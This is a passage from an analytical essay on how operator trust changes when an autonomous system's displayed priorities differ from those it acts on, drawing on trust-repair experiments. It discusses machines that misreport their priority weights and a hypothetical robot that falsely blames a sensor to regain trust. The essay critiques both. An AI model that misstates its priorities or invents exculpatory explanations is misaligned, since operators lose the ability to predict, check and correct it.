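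The case is more useful for showing how such rules stay hidden. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, but the rules applied only in emergencies. Operators had instructions to take over in an emergency, and one who braked during the one-second delay would never have learned what the car was going to do. Someone who saw the car fail to brake could not have told whether the software had missed the pedestrian or was following a rule to delay braking. The investigators could tell which because they had the car's recorded data and Uber's explanation of the design.

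The first public account of the rules was also less precise than the final one. *NTSB Sheds New Light on Self-Driving Uber's Fatal Pedestrian Collision*, a Cars.com article, quotes an earlier NTSB report as stating that emergency braking was, according to Uber, not enabled under computer control, and that the system was not designed to alert the operator. The final report shows that the software could brake at up to about 0.7 g in some emergencies and that it sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact.

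Driving the car themselves could also have misled operators, because it responded differently to pedestrians when Uber's software was in control. Volvo's own emergency braking worked when a person was driving, but it switched off whenever Uber's software took over. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

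### What language models say and what they choose

A language model can describe its priorities fluently, but its choices may not match them. Researchers test this by asking a model about a general principle, then giving it concrete cases where that principle should determine the answer.

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, compiled about 14,800 actions that express particular values, covering twelve cultures and eleven social topics. They compared the values models endorsed with the actions the models chose. The match was imperfect and varied considerably between models and situations.

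Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, made four models choose between two options, first as a matter of general principle and then in a specific situation. They found that a small change in a question's format could often reverse a model's choice.

This makes a mismatch harder to establish than it is for the search robot in the table, which has a stated weight of 0.8 but behaves as if the weight were about 0.6. If a model's choice changes with the wording of the question, it may have no stable weight to compare with its statement. A dispatcher who wants to know whether a model really puts medical care before fuel could describe the same diversion in ten ways. If the model picks the airport with the better hospital nine times, its choices support the stated priority, but if it does so five times, it has no consistent preference in that case and the statement is of very little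 use for predicting what it will recommend next.

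## What does the discovery do to trust?

Researchers do not appear to have published any experiment in which operators see a machine's outcome weights and then learn that it acted on different ones. They have instead studied robots that make mistakes, put speed before safety, keep winnings for themselves or break promises. Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019), for example, had a robot break a promise to its opponent in a game, mainly to compare ways of restoring trust. Such experiments are only indirect evidence of how discovering a mismatch in weights affects trust.

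### One injury, three causes

Suppose the search robot advises a soldier to enter a building, where a gunman wounds him. How this should affect his trust in the robot depends on why it gave that advice.

The cause may be a sensing error, in which a curtain hid the gunman and the drone reported only a 10% chance that he was there. Given that reading, the robot's advice was consistent with its stated health weight of 0.8. The error damages trust in the machine's ability, mainly its ability to scan buildings with curtains. The soldier should want a second scan next time, but he has no reason to doubt the robot's priorities. If he never learns about the curtain, he has little reason to doubt the drone either, since one in ten buildings with a 10% reading should contain a gunman.

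The cause may be a priority that the robot's makers stated openly but the soldier dislikes. With its published weight of 0.6, the robot advises going in at anything below 67%, and the drone reported 50%. The soldier would use a weight of 0.8 and thinks the advice was reckless. He may doubt the robot's benevolence or integrity, but he already knew the weight, so he learns nothing new about it from the injury and can predict the robot's advice as well as before.

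Or the display may have misreported the priority. It gave the weight as 0.8, the drone reported 50%, and the robot sent him in because its actual weight was 0.6. The advice and the injury are the same as when the display showed 0.6, but the soldier had less reason to check the reading himself, because a robot with a weight of 0.8 would have told him to wait. The misreporting damages his trust in the robot's integrity. Once he learns that the weight is 0.6, he can predict the advice again. He will find it harder to trust the rest of the display again, such as the probability of a gunman, which he can't check.

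The user's conclusion also depends on how the mismatch arose. An out-of-date display suggests that the engineers were careless, which is closer to a problem of ability, while a deliberate misstatement gives the user reason to doubt the makers' good will as well.

### The same explosion, explained in two ways

Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, come closest to testing this comparison. They had 44 students act as military scouts in a virtual forest and a virtual village, following a partner that could detect explosives. Half of the students followed a human soldier, and the other half followed a four-legged robot that an experimenter secretly controlled from the next room. The researchers told the students to search the area as thoroughly and quickly as possible.

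In each mission, an explosion went off a few metres ahead, and the partner later explained why. In one mission, it said its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive. In the other, it said it had advised the quickest route because they were losing time. Every student heard both explanations, in varying order, and rated the partner three times on a five-point scale.

| Explanation | Ground of trust | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
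|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak sensor | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Weak sensor | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Weak sensor | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Chose speed | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Chose speed | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Chose speed | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Before the students knew the reason, their ratings of the partner's ability fell about twice as far as their other ratings. They seem to have assumed that the partner had made a mistake. Operators who see the effects of a priority mismatch they don't know about will probably also blame the machine's competence.

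After students heard the explanation about the weak sensor, their ratings of benevolence and integrity returned almost to their starting levels. After they heard that the partner had chosen speed, ratings of benevolence fell further and ratings of integrity hardly changed. The pattern was the same for the soldier and the robot.

Oddly, the partner's perceived ability ended no higher when it had made a choice than when it had failed to detect the explosive. Some students' comments suggest that they blamed the sensor and excused the partner, even when the partner was a robot and the sensor was part of it. The explanation about the sensor also included the admission "I failed to advise you correctly", which Kox and colleagues think may have worked as an apology. The admission could therefore account for some of the difference.

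The partner had never said whether speed or safety came first, so it hadn't misreported the priority that the students discovered. Kox and colleagues suggest that this priority may still have broken the students' unspoken assumption that the partner would protect them. If the partner had announced "safety first" at the start, its perceived integrity would probably have fallen further, but the experiment didn't test this.

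### A robot that keeps the coins

*Evaluation of Performance-Trust vs Moral-Trust Violation in 3D Environment* (Trivedi, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette, 2022) describes an online game that researchers at the University of Massachusetts Lowell designed to compare moral violations of trust with performance violations. A person and a robot search separately for hidden objects over ten rounds. A gold star adds 100 points to the team's score and a red circle subtracts 100. A pink triangle also subtracts 100 from the team's score, but adds 100 to the finder's own. The team loses the same amount with a circle or a triangle, but a robot that collects circles looks incompetent, while one that collects triangles looks selfish.

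In each round, the person decides whether to add the robot's score to the team's total before seeing what the robot collected. This choice measures reliance. A questionnaire at the end measures performance trust (for example, whether the person thinks the robot is capable) and moral trust (for example, whether they think it is sincere). About 100 people played and were paid $4 each. Trivedi and colleagues say the moral violation had a significant effect on trust, but give no figures.

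*Trust in human-robot collaboration*, Nagy's 2023 thesis at Utrecht University, describes a later version by Robinette and colleagues in which players collect coins. The researchers found that a robot's selfishness damaged overall trust more than its incompetence did. Selfishness also lowered moral trust more and made people hesitate longer before cooperating, although incompetence lowered performance trust more.

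Nagy repeated part of that experiment with about 50 people (the thesis gives both 44 and 51). The robot began with the message "Let's work as a team and maximize our team score!" and shared its coins for three rounds. In the remaining four rounds, it either found no coins or found some and kept them. Keeping the coins went against the priority the robot had stated, so this is one of the closer parallels to a priority mismatch, although participants saw no weights.

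Average trust at the end was almost the same for both robots, at 3.62 out of 7 for the selfish one and 3.81 for the incompetent one. But people rated the selfish robot as more competent (5.05 against 3.90) and less ethical (3.10 against 4.00), and after the last round they also rated it as less honest (2.54 against 5.14). Their ratings of reliability did not differ significantly, which makes sense because the team couldn't count on coins from either robot.

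Players could also keep their own coins. In the last round, 61% of those with the selfish robot did so, compared with 22% of those with the incompetent one. Nagy reports no significant difference in these decisions, but the test compared seven percentages from each group, one for each round. In the first four rounds, nobody had yet seen a violation. Comparing the players in the last round (17 of 28 against 5 of 23) gives a p-value of about .01, and the gap was wider in the round before. So people probably cooperated less with the selfish robot, though some may have kept their coins to retaliate.

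The thesis's full experiment had usable data from 217 participants, and most of its robots also apologised or responded in some other way. Moral trust was again much lower after selfish behaviour, and performance trust did not differ significantly. The published version, *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025), reports that moral violations also did more to reduce people's willingness to work with the robot again.

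In *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions*, Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues found much less difference between types of violation. Each of their 44 participants had $50 of real money and lent part of it each round to a runner, either a person or a small humanoid robot, who collected valuable boxes in a maze. In two of the rounds, the runner ran badly, collected boxes that paid only the runner, or ran well but returned less than promised. Participants got the same amount back in all three cases.

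Running badly lowered ratings of ability the most. But ratings of benevolence and integrity fell about equally whatever the runner had done, and so did the amounts people lent. Returning less than promised is a very clear gap between words and deeds, so this result counts against the idea that such gaps are especially damaging. The evidence is weak, because the design left only about seven people for each combination of runner and violation, and Alarcon and colleagues describe the sample as underpowered.

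They also point out that participants may have been confused when a robot kept money it had no use for. Kox and colleagues make a similar criticism of experiments with selfish robots. A search robot that gives the soldier's health less weight than its display shows isn't greedy. Perhaps it does so for the sake of a mission he supports, and people may judge that more leniently than theft.

### Managers who don't do what they say

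The management researcher Tony Simons calls the perceived match between a manager's words and deeds "behavioural integrity". It covers stated values as well as promises, and it doesn't depend on whether the values are good. A manager who openly puts profit first and acts accordingly has behavioural integrity, while one who says safety comes first but promotes whoever finishes fastest does not. The same distinction applies between a robot that publishes its weight of 0.6 and one that uses 0.6 but displays 0.8.

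Nagy reviews research on people that suggests why a single lapse of this kind can damage trust so much. People believe that anyone can have a bad day, so they infer little about competence from one poor performance. But they expect an honest person to be honest in every situation, so one dishonest act looks to them like proof of bad character. They learn little from many honest acts, because a dishonest person may also behave well when it benefits them.

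This reasoning only partly applies to machines. If a robot uses the same weight for every building, one clear contradiction of its stated weight is good evidence about all its advice, perhaps better evidence than one lie is about a manager. But engineers can change the weight overnight, and the old contradiction is then little evidence of what the robot will do next, though it is still some evidence about the people who wrote the display.

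### Can a machine lack integrity?

One could object that integrity requires motives, which machines lack. *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Rezaei Khavas, 2021) notes that research on automation has traditionally taken this view, under which users need to worry only about whether a system works, not whether it will betray them. On this view, a misreported weight is just another malfunction.

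Many people seem to think moral terms don't fit robots. In *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), participants rated a robot called Nao after games in which it supported players equally or unequally. They marked items as not applicable about eight times as often for moral trust as for performance trust. Yet those who answered the moral items gave Nao an average of 4.21 when it was fair and about 2.6 when it was not. These averages leave out the people who marked the items as not applicable, so they may exaggerate how readily people in general judge robots morally.

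The participants trusted Nao's performance more when its unequal support benefited them (5.00) than when it benefited the other player (4.38). An operator who benefits from a machine's hidden priorities may therefore overlook them for longer.

The objection is probably right about motives, but a system's statements and behaviour can differ without any motive. If a petrol pump shows 40 litres and delivers 38, customers stop believing the display without accusing the pump of lying, though they may well accuse the owner of cheating.

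Operators can also blame the people behind a machine. Kox and colleagues argue that a robot's choices reflect its developers' preferences, and that robots patrolling car parks could make people distrust the companies that build and deploy them. They didn't test this, since their questionnaires covered only the partner. Nagy's and Alarcon's trust ratings were also about the partner, so they can't show how people divide blame among a robot, its maker and an employer.

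The effect on trust depends on whom the soldier blames. If the manufacturer misreported the weight to win a contract, he has reason to doubt its other products. If the army ordered the change and didn't tell him, a robot from another manufacturer won't restore his trust, because the army can order the same change again.

Kox and colleagues also cite experiments by Hidalgo and others, which concluded that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their results. If so, operators might forgive a machine for misreporting a weight if nobody was hurt. But in the experiment with the explosion, both missions had the same result, and the explanation still changed trust in the robot as much as in the soldier. However, both partners were virtual characters who said little, which could have hidden a difference in how people judged them.

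### How far distrust spreads

Distrust may extend to machines that have done nothing wrong. Kox and colleagues emphasised to students that they had a new partner for the second mission, but the students trusted it less than the first. Their average trust rating fell from 3.6 to 3.2 if they heard about the weak sensor in the first mission, and from 3.4 to 3.3 if they heard about the choice of speed first. The students may have distrusted the new partner because of the old one, or they may have expected another explosion. The analysis combined human and robot partners, so it can't show whether people generalise more readily about machines than about people.

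Generalising from one machine to others is often justified. A weak sensor may affect a single robot, but a misreported weight affects every robot that runs the same software and display. A soldier who discovers that one robot misreports a weight should therefore distrust the displays on all of those robots. He has less reason to doubt an older model with different software, and very little to doubt another manufacturer's robot.

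Distrust can also pass from one teammate to another. In a model by Guo, Yang and Shi, a person's trust in a robot depends on their own experience and on how much their teammates trust it. A teammate's opinion has more influence if the person trusts that teammate. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a soldier's trust in the robot is 0.8, while that of a colleague who has discovered the mismatch is 0.2. Suppose also that the soldier closes a share of this gap equal to half his trust in the colleague. His trust in the robot then falls to 0.53 if he trusts the colleague at 0.9, but only to 0.71 if he trusts the colleague at 0.3.

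If a colleague warns the soldier "don't trust that robot", the soldier trusts it less but doesn't learn when its advice is bad. He knows which recommendations to question if the colleague says that the robot sends people in at readings of up to 67%. Rumours can also exaggerate the evidence, because three colleagues who heard about the same incident may sound like three independent warnings.

### When people distrust the machine but still use it

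People may say they trust a machine less and still cooperate with it. *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (2017), a survey of research on trust in autonomous systems, describes an experiment in which visitors to a home watched a robot at work. The robot's faults lowered the visitors' reported trust but didn't seem to affect whether they cooperated with it on other tasks. They may have thought those tasks carried little risk or were unrelated to the fault.

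Operators may also have no good alternative. In the experiment by Kox and colleagues, the students had to stay close to their partner and couldn't reply to it. They kept following it even though they had just rated its ability at 2.4 out of 5. They found the partner that chose speed less likeable, but were not significantly less willing to take it on another mission.

Alarcon's participants had more freedom, since they could reduce their loans to $1, and they lent less as the rounds went on. After the violations, they risked more money with the robot than with the human runner, although they rated the two about equally trustworthy. Neither experiment varied whether people had an alternative, so the effect of having one is still a plausible guess.

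Records of reliance can also hide a loss of trust. Suppose the soldier knows that the robot's actual weight is 0.6 and his own is 0.8, and only two of the next 40 buildings have readings between 25% and 67%, where those weights lead to different choices. He could ignore the robot, decide from the drone's readings, and still do what the robot advises at the other 38. A supervisor who counts only how often he follows the advice would record 95% compliance. To notice the change, the supervisor would have to know whether the soldier now looks at the reading before he hears the recommendation.

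## Do apologies, explanations and promises repair it?

A soldier who catches the search robot using a health weight of 0.6 instead of the displayed 0.8 will expect some response from the robot or its maker. In *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction*, Esterwood (2023) distinguishes four kinds of response. An apology expresses regret and usually accepts fault: "I'm sorry, I gave you bad advice." A denial rejects the fault, often by blaming someone else: "My advice was right, but the drone misread the building." An explanation gives a cause: "I was using a weight of 0.6." A promise predicts a change: "From now on I will use 0.8."

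Esterwood suggests that each works in a different way. Apologies may encourage people to forgive, explanations inform them, and promises turn their attention to the future. Denials may work by misinforming people, since they rely largely on inaccurate information. These are hypotheses, but they suggest a difference that can be missing from a trust rating. Unlike the apology, the explanation helps the soldier predict the robot's advice at the next building, because it tells him that "go in" means a risk below about 67%.

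### The accountant and the tax return

Research on robots' apologies draws on earlier experiments about people. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) asked 200 students to imagine they were hiring a senior tax accountant. In a filmed interview, the recruiter told the applicant that her last employer said she had filed a tax return understating a client's income. Some students heard that she hadn't known the tax rules well enough, and others that she had done it on purpose. She then either apologised, taking responsibility and saying it wouldn't happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics.

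A separate group of 71 students rated her just before and just after the accusation, so we can estimate how much trust each response restored. All ratings are out of 7.

| Accusation | Rating | Before accusation | After accusation | After apology | After denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't know the rules | Integrity | 5.32 | 3.51 | 5.32 | 4.27 |
| Didn't know the rules | Willingness to hire | 5.28 | 3.26 | 4.56 | 4.22 |
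| Did it on purpose | Integrity | 5.11 | 2.14 | 2.73 | 4.39 |
| Did it on purpose | Willingness to hire | 4.84 | 2.00 | 3.57 | 4.45 |

When she was accused of ignorance, an apology fully restored her perceived integrity. Her perceived competence was about the same after an apology (4.56) as after a denial (4.46). Students seem to have given her credit for admitting the mistake, but they didn't think she knew the rules any better. The difference in their willingness to hire her was small enough to be due to chance. When she was accused of deliberate cheating, a denial worked much better than an apology on both measures.

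Kim and colleagues attribute this to people's tendency to excuse a single failure of competence but not a single dishonest act. An apology confirms guilt and signals an intention to change, and people give that intention more weight when the failure was one of competence.

An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a manager cares only about the chance that the applicant will repeat what she is accused of. If she apologizes, he is sure that she did it, and he puts the chance of a repeat at 20% if she was ignorant, because she can learn, and 80% if she cheated. If she denies it, he thinks there is a 50% chance that she did it. If she did, she sees no need to change, so he puts the chance of a repeat at 60% for ignorance and 90% for cheating. If she didn't, he puts it at 5% in both cases. On average, the chance of a repeat after a denial is about 33% for ignorance, which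 is worse than the 20% after an apology, and about 48% for cheating, which is much better than the 80% after an apology.

When there is proof of guilt, the manager's figures after a denial become 60% and 90%, and an apology is now better than a denial in both cases.

### When the evidence contradicts the denial

Kim and colleagues tested this with another 444 students, who also read an official ruling that the applicant was guilty or innocent. When the ruling confirmed that she had cheated, students were much less willing to hire her after a denial than after an apology (2.82 against 4.07). But they rated her integrity about equally low in both cases (2.72 and 2.63). Kim and colleagues worry that such a small penalty gives guilty people a reason to lie.

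A manufacturer has less to gain from denying a priority mismatch that can be proven. If the robot's logs record each drone reading, the estimated losses and the advice, investigators can show that the advice followed a weight of 0.6, so a denial would work only until someone reads the logs.

Denial could also make an innocent mistake look dishonest. When the ruling confirmed that the applicant had filed the wrong return out of ignorance, students rated her integrity at 4.60 if she had apologised and 2.62 if she had denied it. The lower rating is almost the same as the one students gave an applicant who had cheated and apologised. A manufacturer whose display was merely out of date would therefore be unwise to insist that it was accurate.

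A manufacturer would be more tempted to lie about the cause of a mismatch than to deny the mismatch itself. The students all judged the same misfiled return, and their reactions depended heavily on whether they were told the cause was ignorance or fraud. Logs can prove that the robot used a weight of 0.6, but not whether anyone chose that weight. A manufacturer that lowered the weight on purpose could therefore admit the mismatch, apologise and blame a software bug. If soldiers react as the students did, this lie would protect the manufacturer's reputation unless its design documents became public.

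### Outside causes, sympathy and written apologies

An apology can also put some of the blame on circumstances. *When More Blame is Better than Less* (Kim, Dirks and colleagues, 2006) compared apologies that accepted the blame with ones that cited outside causes, using a similar hiring scenario and 189 students. Accepting the blame worked better after failures of competence, and citing outside causes worked better after failures of integrity. In WashU's *Asking forgiveness is not always as easy as saying ‘I’m sorry’*, Dirks explains that accepting full blame for an immoral act does little to convince people that it won't happen again.

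For the search robot, an outside cause might be an army order to lower the weight. If the manufacturer invents such an order to protect itself, the soldier will blame the wrong organisation.

Empathy can make a denial more convincing. Bagdasarov, Connelly and Johnson (2019), in *Denial and Empathy*, had 240 students read about a boss whose dishonesty had deprived them of a promotion or the company's accountants of their bonuses. When the students' character confronted him, he either apologised or denied it, with or without showing that he understood their anger. Showing empathy improved trust, and an empathetic denial markedly improved his perceived integrity, even though the denial was a lie.

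Saying nothing doesn't seem to be a good alternative. Bagdasarov and colleagues describe earlier research in which declining to confirm or deny an accusation was a poor response to an integrity violation, and so was apologizing.

Denial doesn't always work better than apology. Fuoli et al. note that experiments on trust between people have consistently favoured denial for integrity violations, while specialists in crisis communication have generally recommended that companies apologise. In *Communication after an integrity-based trust violation*, an experiment with 368 people on an organisation's ethical failure, an apology helped because people found it more credible than an excuse or a refusal to accept responsibility, but it also had a negative effect that worked against this benefit. A company's apology for a misreported weight may therefore work better than the hiring experiments suggest,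 especially if the public already believes the company did it.

The form of an apology may matter too. In *Verbal or Written?*, Gao and Yan (2022) report three experiments in which written apologies worked better after integrity violations and spoken ones after competence violations. They argue that a written apology seems more formal and lasting. But in the first experiment, all 499 students read about an applicant's apology, even when it was supposedly spoken, so the result is weak evidence about how a pilot would respond to a spoken apology in the cockpit compared with a letter from the manufacturer.

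### Machines that apologise for mistakes

In most experiments on trust in machines, the machine makes an error and its priorities aren't in question. In *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* (2022), Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt showed 64 civilians and 65 soldiers videos of two house searches, filmed from the viewpoint of someone walking behind a small drone. In each house, the drone reported that the second floor was clear, but the viewer then met a thief or a smoking bomb that failed to explode. For half of the participants, the drone gave a faulty camera as the reason and added "I am sorry this put you in danger", while for the others it said nothing.

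On a six-point scale, the civilians' average trust fell from 4.45 to 2.73. It then rose by 0.80 if the drone apologised and by 0.34 if it didn't. The soldiers' trust fell from 4.19 to 2.71 and recovered to 3.43, but the apology made no significant difference. Some soldiers said they might say "I was wrong" to each other but would rarely say "I am sorry".

That is a plausible reason for the difference, but the experiment doesn't establish that the two groups responded differently. Kox and colleagues analysed them separately, and an effect can easily be significant in one group and not the other by chance. The groups also differed in other ways, since all the soldiers were men and only about half the civilians were. The apology combined regret with an explanation, so we also can't tell which helped the civilians.

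In one of the two houses, the drone stated its certainty in advance, for example by reporting the second floor clear "with 70% certainty". After the mistake, the civilians trusted this drone 0.43 points more than the one that had given no figure. Admitting a limitation beforehand thus reduced the loss of trust, at least among the civilians. A designer could similarly disclose a system's priorities by displaying the weight of 0.6 before anyone gets hurt.

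A larger experiment found smaller effects. Chen, Luo and Yin (2025), in *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, asked 512 people in China to imagine consulting an AI doctor about fish oil supplements and getting advice that contradicted what they already knew. They then saw an explanation that attributed the problem either to the AI retrieving inaccurate information or to the user not telling it enough. Average trust fell from 5.35 to 3.19 out of 7 after the advice and rose to 3.88 after the explanation, recovering about a third of the loss.

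Trust was slightly higher when the AI doctor blamed itself (3.99) than when it blamed the user (3.77), but whom it blamed accounted for less than 1% of the variation in trust. Blaming the user lowered trust only when the advice appeared in an ordinary chat window (3.49, compared with 3.96 when the AI doctor blamed itself). When the AI doctor had a human-like appearance, trust was about the same whether it blamed the user (4.06) or itself (4.01).

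The human-like doctor also restored more trust with sympathetic remarks (4.26) than with detailed advice on doses and links to further information (3.81). In the chat window, the two kinds of response restored trust equally well. Sympathy doesn't help a patient decide how much fish oil to take, so a designer who chose the human-like doctor's response by how much trust it restored would have chosen the less useful one.

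Esterwood's experiments used a simulated warehouse. A robot fetches boxes, and a person checks their serial numbers against a screen. The robot sometimes brings the wrong box, which wastes time and makes it harder to score points. After three such mistakes, no response fully restored the robot's perceived ability or integrity. Apologies, explanations and promises did about equally well. Denials consistently did worst, which is unsurprising because a person who has just read the wrong serial number can see that the denial is false. The same should apply to an operator who can compare the robot's advice with its stated weight.

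### A robot that puts someone else first

*When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies a situation closer to a disagreement about priorities. Thirty-eight people played a firefighting game with a robot that helped them put out the larger fires. Halfway through, the robot refused to come, telling half of the players "I'm busy" and the other half that it first had to help someone leave the building. It became available again after 30 seconds, and the rest of the game was the same for everyone. The players rated their trust in the robot from 1 to 10 at several points.

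| Robot's response | Before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Had to help someone else | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation did little at first, but by the end of the game the players who received it trusted the robot almost as much as before. The other players had regained only about half of the trust they had lost. The difference at the end was statistically significant, though each group had only 19 people.

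The players also completed a 20-question trust scale before and after the game. Their scores fell by 6.35 points without the explanation and 5.79 with it. These falls are nearly the same size, although Webb and colleagues emphasise that only the first was statistically significant. The explanation may therefore have improved players' immediate answer to "How much do you trust your robot companion now?" more than their wider opinion of the robot.

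This robot had changed its priorities because someone was in danger, and it had never claimed that it would always put the player first. Most people would accept that a trapped person matters more than a fire that can wait half a minute. The result suggests that admitting to a priority can restore trust when the operator approves of that priority. A soldier who learns that the search robot put speed ahead of his health has much less reason to approve.

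Webb and colleagues also describe a study by Bai and Chen in which a robot departed from a person's directions and gave different reasons for doing so. Trust recovered most when the robot blamed outside factors and least when it admitted a failure of integrity, which agrees with the 2006 hiring experiment. In another study they describe, by Sebo and colleagues, a robot broke a promise in a game. That study found that an apology can help when people think the failure came from a lack of competence.

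### Why the results conflict

Reviews of robot studies cited by Esterwood and by Webb and colleagues found mixed results for apologies, explanations and promises. One reason is that getting a box wrong damages different grounds for trust than breaking a promise does. An experiment on faulty sensors therefore can't show whether an apology would repair trust after a system misreports the weight it gives an outcome.

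The timing of the measurements also matters. If Webb and colleagues had stopped after the rating that followed the refusal, they would have concluded that the explanation had almost no effect. Chen and colleagues measured trust straight after the AI doctor's response, so they may have missed a slower recovery. The timing of the response can matter too. In an experiment by Robinette and others, cited by Webb and colleagues, it affected how many people followed a robot out of a building in a simulated emergency. Webb and colleagues' own game can't show the best time to explain, because every player who got the explanation got it at the moment of refusal.

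Trust can also recover without any attempt to repair it. The civilians in the house search regained some trust in the drone that said nothing, perhaps because nothing else had gone wrong. Players' trust also partly recovered after "I'm busy". Everyone in the AI doctor experiment got some response, so we can't tell how much trust would have recovered without one.

In one of Esterwood's experiments, the robot's responses made a significant difference only after its second mistake, and it isn't clear why. An experiment with a single mistake would have missed this effect, and measuring trust only after three mistakes would not have shown when the responses stopped working.

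A priority mismatch will usually recur until someone corrects the software or the display. If the robot promises to use 0.8 but still uses 0.6, the next contradiction will also break that promise.

People's ratings and decisions can also diverge. In the 2004 experiments by Kim and colleagues, a false denial of cheating left ratings of integrity unchanged but made students much less willing to hire the applicant. In the firefighting game, players needed the robot for some of the fires, so their continued use of it is a poor measure of their trust. To judge whether an apology has worked, an airline should look at whether dispatchers still check the planner's recommendations, as well as at their questionnaire answers.

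A human-like appearance helped the AI doctor restore trust, but in Esterwood's warehouse study, people rated a human-like robot's integrity lower than a machine-like robot's when the robot apologised, denied fault or made promises. The studies differed in their tasks, failures and responses, so it is unclear why their results differed.

### Should the machine admit its priorities?

In the most relevant comparison, the earlier experiment with students and hidden explosives, blaming the sensor restored students' belief that the robot was benevolent, while admitting that it had chosen speed lowered that belief further. A designer who wanted only to restore trust would therefore have the robot blame its sensor every time.

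Suppose the search robot sent the soldier in at a reading of 50% because its weight is 0.6, but tells him that the drone's sensor failed and that the true risk was 80%. He forgives it and still believes that its weight is 0.8. At the next ten buildings with a 50% reading, he follows its advice to go in. By his own weight of 0.8, with losses of 10 points, he loses an average of 4 points by entering each building, compared with 2 by waiting. Over the ten buildings, he loses about 40 points instead of 20 and can expect to meet five gunmen without protection.

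The false explanation leaves him trusting the robot's priorities too much and the drone, which worked correctly, too little. He might waste time on second scans, or ignore a correct warning because he thinks the sensor is faulty.

If the robot tells him its weight is 0.6, he will probably like the robot less. But he can still rely on the drone's readings, and he will know which of the robot's recommendations to check. His overall trust will be lower, but it will better match how trustworthy the robot is.

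This improvement is an inference from how the robot works. The explosives experiment measured what students thought of their partner but not whether they could predict its advice. Having people predict the advice after a true explanation and after a false one could show how much their accuracy improves relative to the trust they lose.

The false explanation would be the more successful repair under the definitions used in most of these experiments. Chen and colleagues, for instance, define repair as any increase in trust above its level after the failure. Kox and colleagues caution that maximising trust isn't a goal in itself, because people should keep judging whether to trust the machine at a given moment. Webb and colleagues suggest aiming for enough trust to continue working together, which may also avoid overtrust.

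Operators can't tell whether an explanation is true from how convincing it sounds. Players in the firefighting game couldn't see whether the robot was helping someone leave the building, so an invented rescue would have restored just as much trust. People who consulted the AI doctor all saw it make the same mistake, but they were given one of two different causes for it. Designers who choose the explanations that raise trust most in tests may end up using false ones without intending to deceive anyone.

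An apology doesn't create the same conflict if it comes with the true explanation. The manufacturer could tell the soldier that the display was wrong, that the robot used a weight of 0.6, and that the company is sorry. The evidence suggests that expressing regret might help a little, although soldiers may prefer a plain "we were wrong". The soldier most needs the weight, which he can compare with the robot's advice at the next building where the drone reports a risk between 25% and 67%.

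## What must change before operators should rely on the machine again?

Once the manufacturer tells the soldier that the search robot's health weight is 0.6, he can predict its advice. But while the display still shows 0.8, it will mislead the next soldier who uses the robot. Nothing stops the weight from changing again, either. Someone has to correct the robot or its display, show that the correction works, and teach crews what has changed. Until then, the army has to decide how much the robot may do.

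### Limiting what the machine decides

In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, Webb and Hunt (2026) write that when people trust a robot less than a task requires, a team can either raise their trust or give them more control so that the task requires less of it. They propose that teams agree before a mission on when control should pass from the robot to a person. A slow rover mapping an empty building could work alone, but an unreliable drone flying near civilians would need a person to supervise or steer it. They also argue that people must keep responsibility for value judgements, so a robot choosing between watching a target building and helping a civilian get out should refer the choice to a human.

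If investigators already know that the search robot uses a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.8, they need to restrict only some of its advice. With equal losses, both weights give the same advice when the drone's reading is below 25% or above 67%, so the robot can keep advising in those cases. Between those figures, it can show the soldier the reading and leave the decision to him. If one building in 20 has such a reading, he will go without advice about twice in a mission of 40 buildings. If investigators don't yet know the cause, they can't tell which recommendations are affected, and the robot should stop advising altogether until they do.

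Some evidence supports limiting a machine's power to act before limiting its power to advise. *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lyons, Clark and colleagues, 2017) cites a meta-analysis in which performance suffered most after a failure if the automation had been carrying out actions itself. Those failures were malfunctions, though, so where to set the limit for a machine with the wrong priorities is a matter of engineering judgement.

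Handing control to a person helps only if that person is ready to take it, and the operator in the Tempe crash was looking at her phone. A soldier who has followed the robot for months may be out of practice at judging the drone's readings himself, so his commander should probably also slow the search down.

### Finding the cause and correcting the right thing

If the display is out of date, engineers only have to update the number it shows. But if a flight planner measures medical care by the distance to a trauma centre, adjusting the weight on medical care won't help, because the measure is wrong. If a robot gives misleading advice because it predicts that distrustful people will do the opposite, engineers have to change how it uses that prediction.

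Investigators can separate these causes by replaying recorded cases on a copy of the software and changing one thing at a time. Suppose the robot advised entering a building with a 50% reading. If setting the health weight to 0.8 in the replay changes the advice to "wait", the wrong weight explains the error. If it doesn't, they can check the estimated losses or any background information the robot used. Replaying cases is more conclusive than inferring the weight from advice in the field, because the investigators control every input. Logic and ordinary engineering practice support this step, not experiments about trust.

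They can then end the mismatch by either setting the robot's weight to 0.8 or correcting the display to 0.6. Changing the robot makes it behave as the display led soldiers to expect, but they will have to wait more. If the display is corrected instead, the search stays fast, but soldiers will learn that the robot takes risks they may reject. The army should make this decision, rather than whoever maintains the software, because it is responsible for both the soldiers and the mission. In either case, the display should read the weight from the same file as the robot, so that nobody can update one and forget the other.

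A correction can also cause new problems, as the ACAS X team found during tuning. Engineers who raise the search robot's health weight should check every other decision that uses it, such as the choice of route between buildings.

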